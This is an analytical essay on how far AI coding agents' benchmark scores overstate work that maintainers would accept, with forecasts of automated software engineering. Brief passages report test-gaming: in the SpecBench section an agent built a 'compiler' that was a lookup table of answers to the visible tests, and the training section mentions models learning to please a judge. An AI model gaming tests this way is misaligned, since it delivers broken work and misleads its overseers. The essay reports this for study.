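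Long tasks also tend to have less complete instructions. METR noted in January 2026 that its tasks are all self-contained, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration. It is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that the agent gets as much feedback from a manager as an employee does, or none at all, and METR has no tasks with back-and-forth between agent and person that could settle the question. METR also warned that an agent that needs half as many interventions may still need more than half as much human help, because its remaining failures are probably more complex.

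### When agents build on their own code

Code with a poor early design may pass every test at first and cause trouble only later. Most benchmarks miss this because the agent makes one change to code that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own code in each of 36 problems, over three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designed its first version around Python has to rewrite much of it when the other languages are added.

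At each stage, core tests check what the specification describes or shows, and further hidden tests check error handling and less obvious cases. The share of solutions that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Among those solutions, the share that also passed all the other new tests fell from 40% to about 19%.

A constant loss in logits would have produced part of that fall. The two pass rates differed by about 1.7 logits at the first stage and 2.1 at the last. If the difference had stayed at 1.7, the ratio between them would still have widened from 2.5 to about 3.7. With a slope of 0.6, the extra 0.4 logits would increase a horizon discount by a factor of about 1.6. This modest growth may have a cause other than task length, since the later stages may contain harder features. The stricter standard here is also a fuller set of tests, which may not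 agree with a maintainer's judgment.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two properties that matter to maintainers. These were erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in overly complicated functions, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicate or needlessly wordy. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Both were at least twice as high as in 473 open-source Python repositories, where they also rose more slowly. Prompts that asked for clean code reduced the initial verbosity by up to about a third but didn't slow the decline in code quality. If this result holds more widely, better prompting would close more of the review gap on short tasks than on long projects.

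### Larger programs, thinner tests

The gap between results on easy and demanding tests also grows with program size. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs, from a 1,500-line parser for the JSON data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required, for example whether a database could join two tables, group the results and filter the groups in one query.

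The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on programs of every size. But one agent's database passed only 35% of the hidden tests, because it handled each feature separately and couldn't pass information from one to another. The number of connections between features can grow much faster than the number of features, since 5 features form 10 pairs and 20 form 190.

Across all runs, the average gap between the visible and hidden scores rose with program size. Zhao and colleagues focus on the gap's 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. It rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size is a weak predictor, though, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

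The larger programs also had far fewer tests for their size. Programs under 10,000 lines averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while those over 25,000 averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests. That is one test per 96 lines in the small programs and one per 844 in the large ones, so part of the gap's growth may come from having fewer tests per line. But adding visible tests that combined features shrank the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database and widened it by 25 points for a C compiler.

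METR's agents couldn't see the tests that graded them, whereas the agents in *SpecBench* could work towards a visible score. One produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Such cases were rare, but they mean the size of the gap in *SpecBench* doesn't apply to a benchmark with hidden tests. The more common failure, features that work alone but not together, could affect either kind of benchmark.

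### Why the discount might stay constant

Repairs may take a fixed share of a task's time. In its August 2025 study, METR estimated that repairing the changes that passed the tests would take about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. At that rate, a 30-hour task would leave 10 hours of repairs. A maintainer would surely reject the change, but the agent would still have saved two thirds of the work, the same share as on a one-hour task. A yes-or-no review can therefore show a growing gap even when the share of time saved is constant. METR had repair estimates for only four passing changes, too few to show whether the share is the same at every length.

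People can also split a long job into a series of short ones. Suppose a 32-hour job consists of 16 two-hour changes, and reviewers accept 60% of the agent's first attempts. The chance that all 16 are acceptable without correction is about 0.03%. But if someone reviews each change before the agent starts the next, and spends 40 minutes repairing each rejected change, the repairs take 4.3 hours on average. That is 13% of the job, and the share would be the same for a job ten times as long. This calculation assumes that someone can divide the job into sensible pieces, and that reviewers catch design faults before later changes depend on them. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* had no such reviews.

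Agents can do some of this checking themselves. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how an agent can write its own tests and use them to keep improving its code. A bad decision then matters less, because the agent will probably notice the failure and fix it. The essay estimates that this makes horizons on easy-to-verify tasks about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. In two trial projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. The code quality was low, but the author has since developed methods that would probably have made most of it acceptable.

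The same essay directly estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and adds that the difference didn't seem to be growing rapidly. This is an informed impression from early 2026, not a measurement, and the gap it describes is far smaller than the 18-fold difference between OpenAI's October records and METR's latest estimate.

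### Half a million lines in 11 days

The maintainer of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, accepted a very long piece of work from agents. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Sumner, had agents translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that this would have taken three engineers about a year. The agents took 11 days and used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

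If the agents had had a 95% chance of meeting each of thousands of untested requirements, and nobody had corrected their mistakes, the port would almost certainly have failed. But Sumner ran it as a long series of small, checked steps. He first spent about three hours with the model on rules for translating Zig into Rust. The agents tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other agents reviewed each translated file with instructions to find faults. They saw the code but not the first agent's reasoning. When agents began to justify workarounds in long comments, Sumner told the reviewers to reject them, and the problem stopped within hours.

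The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days. None of the translated code compiled, and fixing the compiler errors took about another 12 hours. The agents could start using Bun's tests only after that. The tests are written in TypeScript and work whatever language Bun is written in. Bun has about 60,000 of them, with over a million checks. That is roughly one test for every nine lines of the old code, about 90 times as many per line as in the large *SpecBench* programs. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on every platform.

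The tests still missed 19 regressions that people have since found and fixed, which is a small number for a program of this size. In one, an agent had left in a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

The port is an exception partly because of these tests and partly because the design already existed in the old program. Sumner asked for the same architecture in a new language, so the agents had few early design choices to get wrong, and they could check the old code when a requirement was unclear. Most long projects don't start with a finished version of the product. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days. He read much of the code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, but he couldn't review a million new lines as closely as METR's maintainers reviewed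 patches. The port shows that length alone doesn't rule out acceptance, but it is little evidence of the odds for a new product of the same size.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild an existing program without its source code. Their version must match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, according to The Decoder, though every model failed the most complex programs. Some models may have seen the original programs in training. The scores show that agents can reproduce a large program's behaviour, but they don't measure whether anyone could maintain the code.

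### Comparing METR's two reviews

On first reading, METR's two studies suggest that the gap grows with task length. In the August 2025 study, the human versions of the changes averaged over 500 lines, and reviewers accepted none of the agent's work that passed the tests. In the March 2026 study, the human versions averaged about 17 lines, and maintainers accepted about half of the passing patches after adjustment for noise.

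But only four of the changes reviewed in August had passed the tests. Maintainers accepted none of the four, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50%. The August study had no golden baseline, so the fairest comparison is with the unadjusted March rate of about 40%. At that rate, maintainers would reject four passing changes in a row 13% of the time.

The two sets of tasks also differ less in working time than in lines of code. The August tasks took people 78 minutes on average, and METR counts a SWE-bench issue in the 15-minute to 1-hour band as 30 minutes. Many of the extra lines came from the projects' requirements. For example, the human-written function for slicing strings by grapheme clusters has only about 40 lines, but METR notes that the full change needed a lot of additional code.

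Line counts don't predict which SWE-bench issues agents can solve, either. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 12 issues that none of 19 agents solved, despite their simple fixes, to 25 that agents always solved. The size of the fix didn't distinguish the groups, and one unsolved issue has a three-line fix. Five of the 90 features examined differed significantly, and all five concerned the tests or the issue description. Chance alone would produce four or five such differences, so the comparison doesn't establish what made the unsolved issues hard.

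The studies used different reviewers and had different rules on missing tests, which could also explain much of the contrast. Even within the March study, with the same models, the gap for pytest was more than twice the gap for scikit-learn.

The March horizons are another hint that the gap grows with task length, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the shortest test horizon and also the smallest discount. But this evidence comes from one model with 30 reviewed patches, and METR had to extrapolate the horizons. Merge rates on GitHub also fall slightly for larger changes, but there are no matching test scores for those changes.

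### A study that could settle the question

METR could start to answer this with data it already has. For each patch in the March study, the maintainers estimated how long they would need to write a proper version from scratch. METR instead fitted its horizon curves to SWE-bench's broad time bands, and it published no acceptance rates by the maintainers' estimates. Comparing acceptance rates across those estimates would cover only short tasks, but it could be done within the same project and with the same reviewer.

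A stronger test would use tasks of, say, 30 minutes, 4 hours and 32 hours from the same projects, with human times from people who know the code equally well. The same maintainers would review all the work that passed hidden tests, without knowing who wrote it. They would also need to review human changes of each length, because they may reject more of the long ones. If they accepted 40% of the agents' short changes and 68% of the human ones, but 25% and 43% of the long ones, the agents' acceptance rate would be just under 60% of the human rate at both lengths. The apparent growth in the gap would come entirely from stricter review of long changes.

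The study would also need models of different strength, with weaker ones on the short tasks and stronger ones on the long tasks. Researchers could then compare models that pass the tests equally often and see whether review lowers the success rate by more logits on longer tasks. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 40%, they would need about 95 passing changes at each length, or more if many were attempts at the same task. METR's maintainers reviewed 265 passing patches in March, so the number is realistic, although a 32-hour change takes much longer to review.

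FrontierCode could be used to test whether the gap grows with task length, and with less work, because Lu and colleagues already have maintainers' merging criteria for every task. Epoch AI notes that Cognition reports a pass-or-fail rate as well as the weighted score. Cognition would still have to add how long each task takes a human and report how often a patch that works correctly fails for another reason.

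Any of these designs should also measure the time needed to finish a change, including revisions, as METR has suggested. Otherwise a 32-hour change that needs ten minutes of repairs counts as the same failure as one that needs a complete rewrite.

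## Does the gap narrow as models improve?

The newest coding agents' test-passing solutions pass quality checks more often than those of slightly older agents on the same tasks. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, about 40% of the test-passing solutions by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also met a quality standard, compared with over 60% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. However, METR's March 2026 study of older models found weak evidence that the gap was widening.

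### The trend in METR's March study

METR fitted a straight line to the five models' success rates by release date, once for the tests and once for the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. The table shows how this difference varied with the data METR included. A positive number means the gap widened.

| Data | Growth of the gap, points per year | Standard error |
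|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the golden baseline | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best available at release, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn issues, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx issues, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest issues, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

METR calls this weak evidence. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it falls by more than half without GPT-5, the one model that wasn't the best available at release. The standard errors also don't account for how much the trend would change with a different set of models. On scikit-learn, the gap appears to have narrowed, though that could be chance.

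The comparison of task horizons is even less precise. The estimated doubling time is 9.8 months shorter when tests score the work than when maintainers review it, but the 95% interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. The interval is probably so lopsided because horizons based on maintainer review hardly rise in some of the resampled data, which makes their doubling time very long. METR adds that the result changes with small choices in the analysis, and that SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths to measure the difference well.

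Even a precise trend in percentage points would be hard to interpret, because the gap grows as test scores rise even if maintainers accept a constant share of passing patches. Maintainers reviewed test-passing patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 30 of the 95 issues, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 63. A line through all five models' counts rises by about 28 percentage points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of these patches, the adjusted average, acceptance would have risen by 16 points a year and the gap would have grown by 12. The measured growth of 9.6 points is slightly less. So the trend doesn't suggest that maintainers accepted a smaller share of newer models' passing patches, and a constant share would leave the horizon discount roughly unchanged.

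### From broken code to clumsy code

Acceptance rates also understate progress between models. Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it passed the tests on many issues where the older model had failed them, and maintainers objected only to the code quality of those patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. Because a patch fails whether it has one serious fault or three, a model can get much closer to acceptable work before its acceptance rate rises.

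METR doesn't explain why GPT-5 did worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. All the models ran in the same agent software, which may have suited some better than others. The study included only one OpenAI model, so we can't tell whether the weakness is specific to GPT-5 or reflects a more general difference between the companies.

The difference doesn't seem to have lasted. Orlanski and colleagues measured the code of several later models in *SlopCodeBench*. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, the share of a program's complexity in overly complicated functions fell from 73% to 49%, and the share of redundant lines fell from 50% to 32%. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, both shares rose slightly, from 70% to 76% and from 43% to 48%.

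### Did acceptance stop rising in 2025?

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalyses only the maintainers' decisions from the March study and concludes that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the five models' acceptance rates: a gently rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant rate. It tests each with leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the description to four models, predicts the acceptance rate of the fifth, and repeats this with each model left out in turn. The constant rate had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

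These numbers correspond to typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points, so the constant rate predicts best, by a small margin. The test also disadvantages a sloping line. Four of the five models came out within about seven months of each other, and predicting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from those four requires extending the line eight months further back, which magnifies any error in its slope.

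By a rough calculation, a trend could do worse than a constant rate, on average, even if the adjusted acceptance rate truly rose 16 points a year. With these release dates, that would happen if models typically fell more than about 8 points above or below the trend. Sampling error alone is about 6 points, and real differences between models would add to the scatter.

Readers also pointed out that GPT-5, which comes near the end of the series, pulls the line down, and that without it the Claude models show some improvement. Some said that being mergeable on the first attempt, with no feedback, is a high standard even for people. Others thought that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which the study didn't include, were clearly better. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that newer models may be better, but points out that people had claimed similar jumps throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge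 rates as carefully for the later models.

### Newer models on the same tasks

*Senior SWE-Bench* provides a comparison for later models, using 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. A "basic" solve passes every behavioural test, including tests that an AI agent adapts to the solution. A "tasteful" solve must also satisfy a rubric for the task, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's practices, and compare well enough with an expert's solution. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the code's quality instead of maintainers. Snorkel AI averages their scores and applies low thresholds, which it calibrated against human reviewers.

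| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of basic solves that are tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

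Both companies' models improved on quality, but unevenly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests slightly less often than Opus 4.7 but had far more tasteful solves. Opus 5's basic solve rate then rose by 18 points, but its tasteful rate rose by only four. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, attributes most of the jump in basic solves to tasks that involve investigating and fixing a bug. Each share in the last column is based on roughly 40 to 60 solved tasks and has a standard error of about 7 points. The drop in this share from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could therefore be due to chance, but the rise from the oldest to the newest model in each family probably isn't.

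The quality checks lowered the pass rates of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 by about 1.3 logits on average, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 by about 0.9. At an illustrative slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, the horizon measured with quality checks grew by about 0.6 doublings more than the horizon measured by tests alone. With a 3.6-month doubling time, accounting for this narrowing would move a forecast a little over two months earlier than assuming a constant discount. The remaining 0.9-logit reduction corresponds to a horizon about a third as long as the test-only one.

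### Can instructions and revision close the gap?

METR expected better prompting to fix many of the quality problems, but general requests for good code seem to do little. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and then tested ten techniques on four models. When the models had a single attempt, asking for high-quality code increased the number of maintainability warnings from static analyzers (programs that check code without running it) for every model. It barely changed the code's complexity or the ratings by language-model judges.

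Techniques that use several attempts score higher mostly because they use more computing. Kadam compared them with best-of-n sampling, which draws several independent solutions and keeps the one a program ranks highest. With the same number of model calls, best-of-n sampling matched or beat self-revision and a reviewer agent in at least 13 of 16 comparisons each. In a larger test on one model, 51 of 66 techniques improved on a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n sampling, no more than would be expected by chance. Most of these tests used single functions, so the techniques might help more when an agent works in a large project.

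Project-specific instructions address a different problem, since a model can't follow a rule it doesn't know about. Agents in *FrontierCode* get each project's rules and still often fall short. *FrontierCode* reports no comparison without the rules, so the size of the rules' effect is unknown. In *SlopCodeBench*, prompts for cleaner code improved the first version but raised the cost of each stage by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

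Choosing between different models' solutions could help more. On *Senior SWE-Bench*, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had tasteful solves on 33 of about 95 tasks. According to Ehrenberg, all three succeeded on only 13 tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55. Always picking the best of the three solutions would therefore have produced 55 tasteful solves. An automatic judge would make some wrong choices and achieve fewer.

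Revision after a maintainer's review might be more effective than self-revision because the maintainer explains what is wrong. If maintainers accept a share q of passing patches at first, and one revision rescues a share r of the rest, the share they finally accept is:

accepted share = q + (1 − q) · r

With q at 58% and r at 50%, the accepted share rises to 79%. By the fixed-share formula with a slope of 0.6, the horizon discount would shrink from about eightfold to just under twofold. One more round of work could therefore close most of the gap, but the 50% is only an assumption. The March study gave agents no second attempt, and the experiments above measured quality with automatic tools and judges rather than with maintainers' decisions before and after a revision. A maintainer also spends time writing the review, so the longer horizon would describe the agent and the reviewer together.

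### Training for tests or for quality

Training could widen the gap if the reward depends only on tests. A clean patch and a clumsy one would then get the same reward if both pass, so training wouldn't favour the clean one. It would also reinforce wrong code that passes the tests.

Better tests address only part of this problem. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an AI judge removed training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. This made the rewards more reliable without lowering results on a standard benchmark. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) supplements test results with a model's judgments against a rubric, arguing that a final test result shows whether the patch works but gives little guidance on the quality of the steps that led to it.

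A model trained on judgments of quality may learn to satisfy the judge rather than write better code. Kadam reviewed studies in which fixes satisfied an analyzer but not human reviewers, and in which models learned through reinforcement learning to write trivial code. In Kadam's own tests, models that revised their code in response to an analyzer's warnings reduced the number of warnings, but a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for every model.

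So far, training for tests doesn't seem to have made code worse overall. Kadam found that the more capable of 13 current models wrote more maintainable and secure code without special techniques, though not faster code. Even so, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in a security benchmark based on real repositories.

The *Senior SWE-Bench* result is also less certain because models could learn to please the judge. If developers train models on ratings from similar judges, the measured gap could narrow faster than the gap a maintainer would see. Maintainers could check this by reviewing test-passing patches from Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, without knowing which model wrote them.

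## How do forecasts of automated software engineering treat the gap?

The main forecasts of automated software engineering allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work, but the forecasters chose the size of the allowance mostly by judgment. Some forecasters require a longer horizon on METR's tasks than they think the job requires. Others add months for skills that benchmarks leave out, or skip horizons and estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The allowance often affects the forecast less than whether horizons keep doubling at the same pace or double faster over time.

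### A ten-year horizon for six months of real work

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the dates behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

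Their simpler method extends METR's trend in 80% horizons. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of about six months on real work, as timed by the best engineers. On METR's tasks he required ten years, 20 times longer, because he thought real work gives poorer feedback and because METR times people who are neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code. He also thought some scoring programs are unrealistically strict, which was a reason to require less. His 80% range for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years.

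Jurkovic required a horizon of only a month and a half on METR's tasks. He pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so agents might outperform people long before their horizon reached ten years. The two forecasters' requirements differ about 80-fold, yet both gave a median date in 2027.

### Adding months for each gap

Lifland trusted a second method more because it estimates the gaps between benchmarks and real work one at a time. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour research problems. Extrapolating the trend gave a date in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close each remaining gap. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch did the same.

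| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests provided, and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Median date for a superhuman coder** | **2028** | **2027** | **2032** |

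The simulation shortens these times as AI begins to speed up AI research. In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated this effect and made the median date about nine months too early.

The estimate in the third row comes closest to addressing the problem with test-only scoring. Jurkovic based it partly on METR's messiness ratings. On tasks under an hour, the best success rate on messier tasks in February 2025 was lower than models had reached on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was only seven months. He expected progress on long projects to close much of this gap anyway, and he thought training on checkable work might also improve performance on other work.

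No row covers working code that a maintainer would reject, so any allowance for it has to come from "anything else". Lifland's estimates for missing feedback and "anything else" total 11.5 months. The sevenfold discount in METR's March 2026 study would mean a similar delay, 12.6 months at the 4.5-month doubling time he assumed. His total allowance was therefore reasonable for a discount of that size, although he made it before METR had measured one.

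*Comments on AI 2027* quotes a critic who objects that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so new gaps keep appearing once AI has closed the old ones. It replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding would take, but concedes that the pattern is a warning. FutureSearch's larger estimates leave more room for such surprises. Its overall forecast was 2033, a year later than its model's output. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the extra year was mainly to allow for government intervention, geopolitical trouble, and AI companies that run into trouble or have other priorities.

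### Rerunning the forecast with a larger discount

Lifland and Jurkovic's extrapolation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. A working year has 2,000 hours, so a ten-year horizon is 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting point, or 16.3 doublings.

Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would take equally long and another 45% that each would take 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to doublings that each take 10% longer. For n doublings, the waiting times in months are:

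equal doublings: 4.5 · n

shrinking doublings: 45 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

lengthening doublings: 45 · (1.1ⁿ − 1)

The table adds about three months to each result. This is four months for reaching the required cost and speed, minus 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they release.

| Required horizon on METR's tasks | Discount | Equal doublings | Shrinking doublings | Lengthening doublings |
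|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | Dec 2029 | Feb 2028 | Jun 2033 |
| 10 years (Lifland's choice) | 20 | Jul 2031 | Jul 2028 | May 2039 |
| 70 years | 140 | Aug 2032 | Sep 2028 | Nov 2044 |

The last row multiplies Lifland's discount by another seven, which probably counts some of the same shortfall twice. The extra factor of seven delays the date by 13 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only two months if each doubling is faster than the one before, because the last few doublings then take so little time. In that second case the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so no discount could push the date past early 2029.

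Lifland's date comes three years earlier if each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, rather than the same time, and almost eight years later if each takes more. A discount that grows with the horizon moves the date less. If real horizons rose only as the 0.7 power of horizons on METR's tasks, with no discount at 15 minutes, the discount would reach a factor of 35 by the time the real horizon was six months. That would delay the date by 23 months if doubling times stayed equal and by about five months if they shrank.

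These dates are later than Lifland's published median of August 2027, mainly because the calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to AI research. His corrections in May 2025 moved that median to February 2029. The largest correction added 13 months by modelling the diminishing returns to research effort more carefully. A sevenfold discount causes the same delay if each doubling takes the same time.

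### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. Its milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

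The required horizon had to include any allowance for real work. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. He and Lifland had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, his to 4 and Lifland's to 4.5.

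| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Greenblatt's estimate seems similar to Lifland's. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) who appears to be Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely and said he was close to Lifland, with a somewhat earlier date for an automated coder.

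By August, the forecasters wanted an alternative to horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings over 21 months, with an automated coder arriving in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it includes AI's effect on the pace of AI research.

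Uplift reflects real work better than a time horizon does, because time spent checking and repairing an agent's code should lower uplift. But Kokotajlo had to choose his starting value from very different estimates. METR's second productivity trial suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave a geometric mean of 4. The formula gives an automated coder in September 2027 if the starting value is 4, and in spring 2030 if it is 1.04.

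The growth rate is also uncertain. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months takes into account Anthropic surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Those two numbers aren't quite comparable because, as the AI Futures Project notes, the first is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. If staff always exaggerated uplift minus one by the same factor, only the starting point would be wrong, not the growth rate, much as with a constant horizon discount.

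The forecasters added a third method based on revenue, since customers presumably pay more for agents that do more useful work. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

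Lifland also sets his forecast later than his model's output to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He did the same in 2025, when his gaps model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028 and his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### METR's model without horizons

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original horizon paper, forecasts automation without using horizons. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for when AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development is in 2032.

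The share of tasks that AI can do, f, follows a logistic curve:

f = σ(v · (log E − log E₅₀))

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v describes how quickly better models lead to more automation. If AI automates a fraction f of the tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). METR's starting range for f was 25% to 50% in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times.

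A forecast could overestimate AI's real usefulness by setting this starting share too high. In January 2026, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, from 5-fold better software and 2.6-fold more computing power. At that rate, with v in the middle of Kwa's range, the share of tasks AI can do takes about 15 months to rise from 25% to 50%. If AI could do only a quarter of the tasks when a forecaster thought it could do half, the milestone would arrive roughly 15 months later than forecast.

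An error in v matters more. At the same growth rate, going from 50% to 99% takes 2.7 years at the fast end of Kwa's range and 7.5 years at the slow end. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, too, v and diminishing returns to software research affected the date most. He suggests estimating v from repeated uplift studies, or from horizons with a correction for the difference between real and benchmark tasks. If that difference grew with task length, v would be lower and the date later.

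Kwa deliberately made other assumptions that delay the date: horizons don't accelerate on their own, AI never automates every task, and people can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

### The November 2026 forecasts

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. This milestone is more demanding than an automated coder, because a company would have to prefer relying on AI researchers alone to employing the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

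| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of current acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Extrapolating AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
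| Extrapolating uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

None of the simpler extrapolations uses a task horizon. The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Under the AI Futures Model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's parameters.

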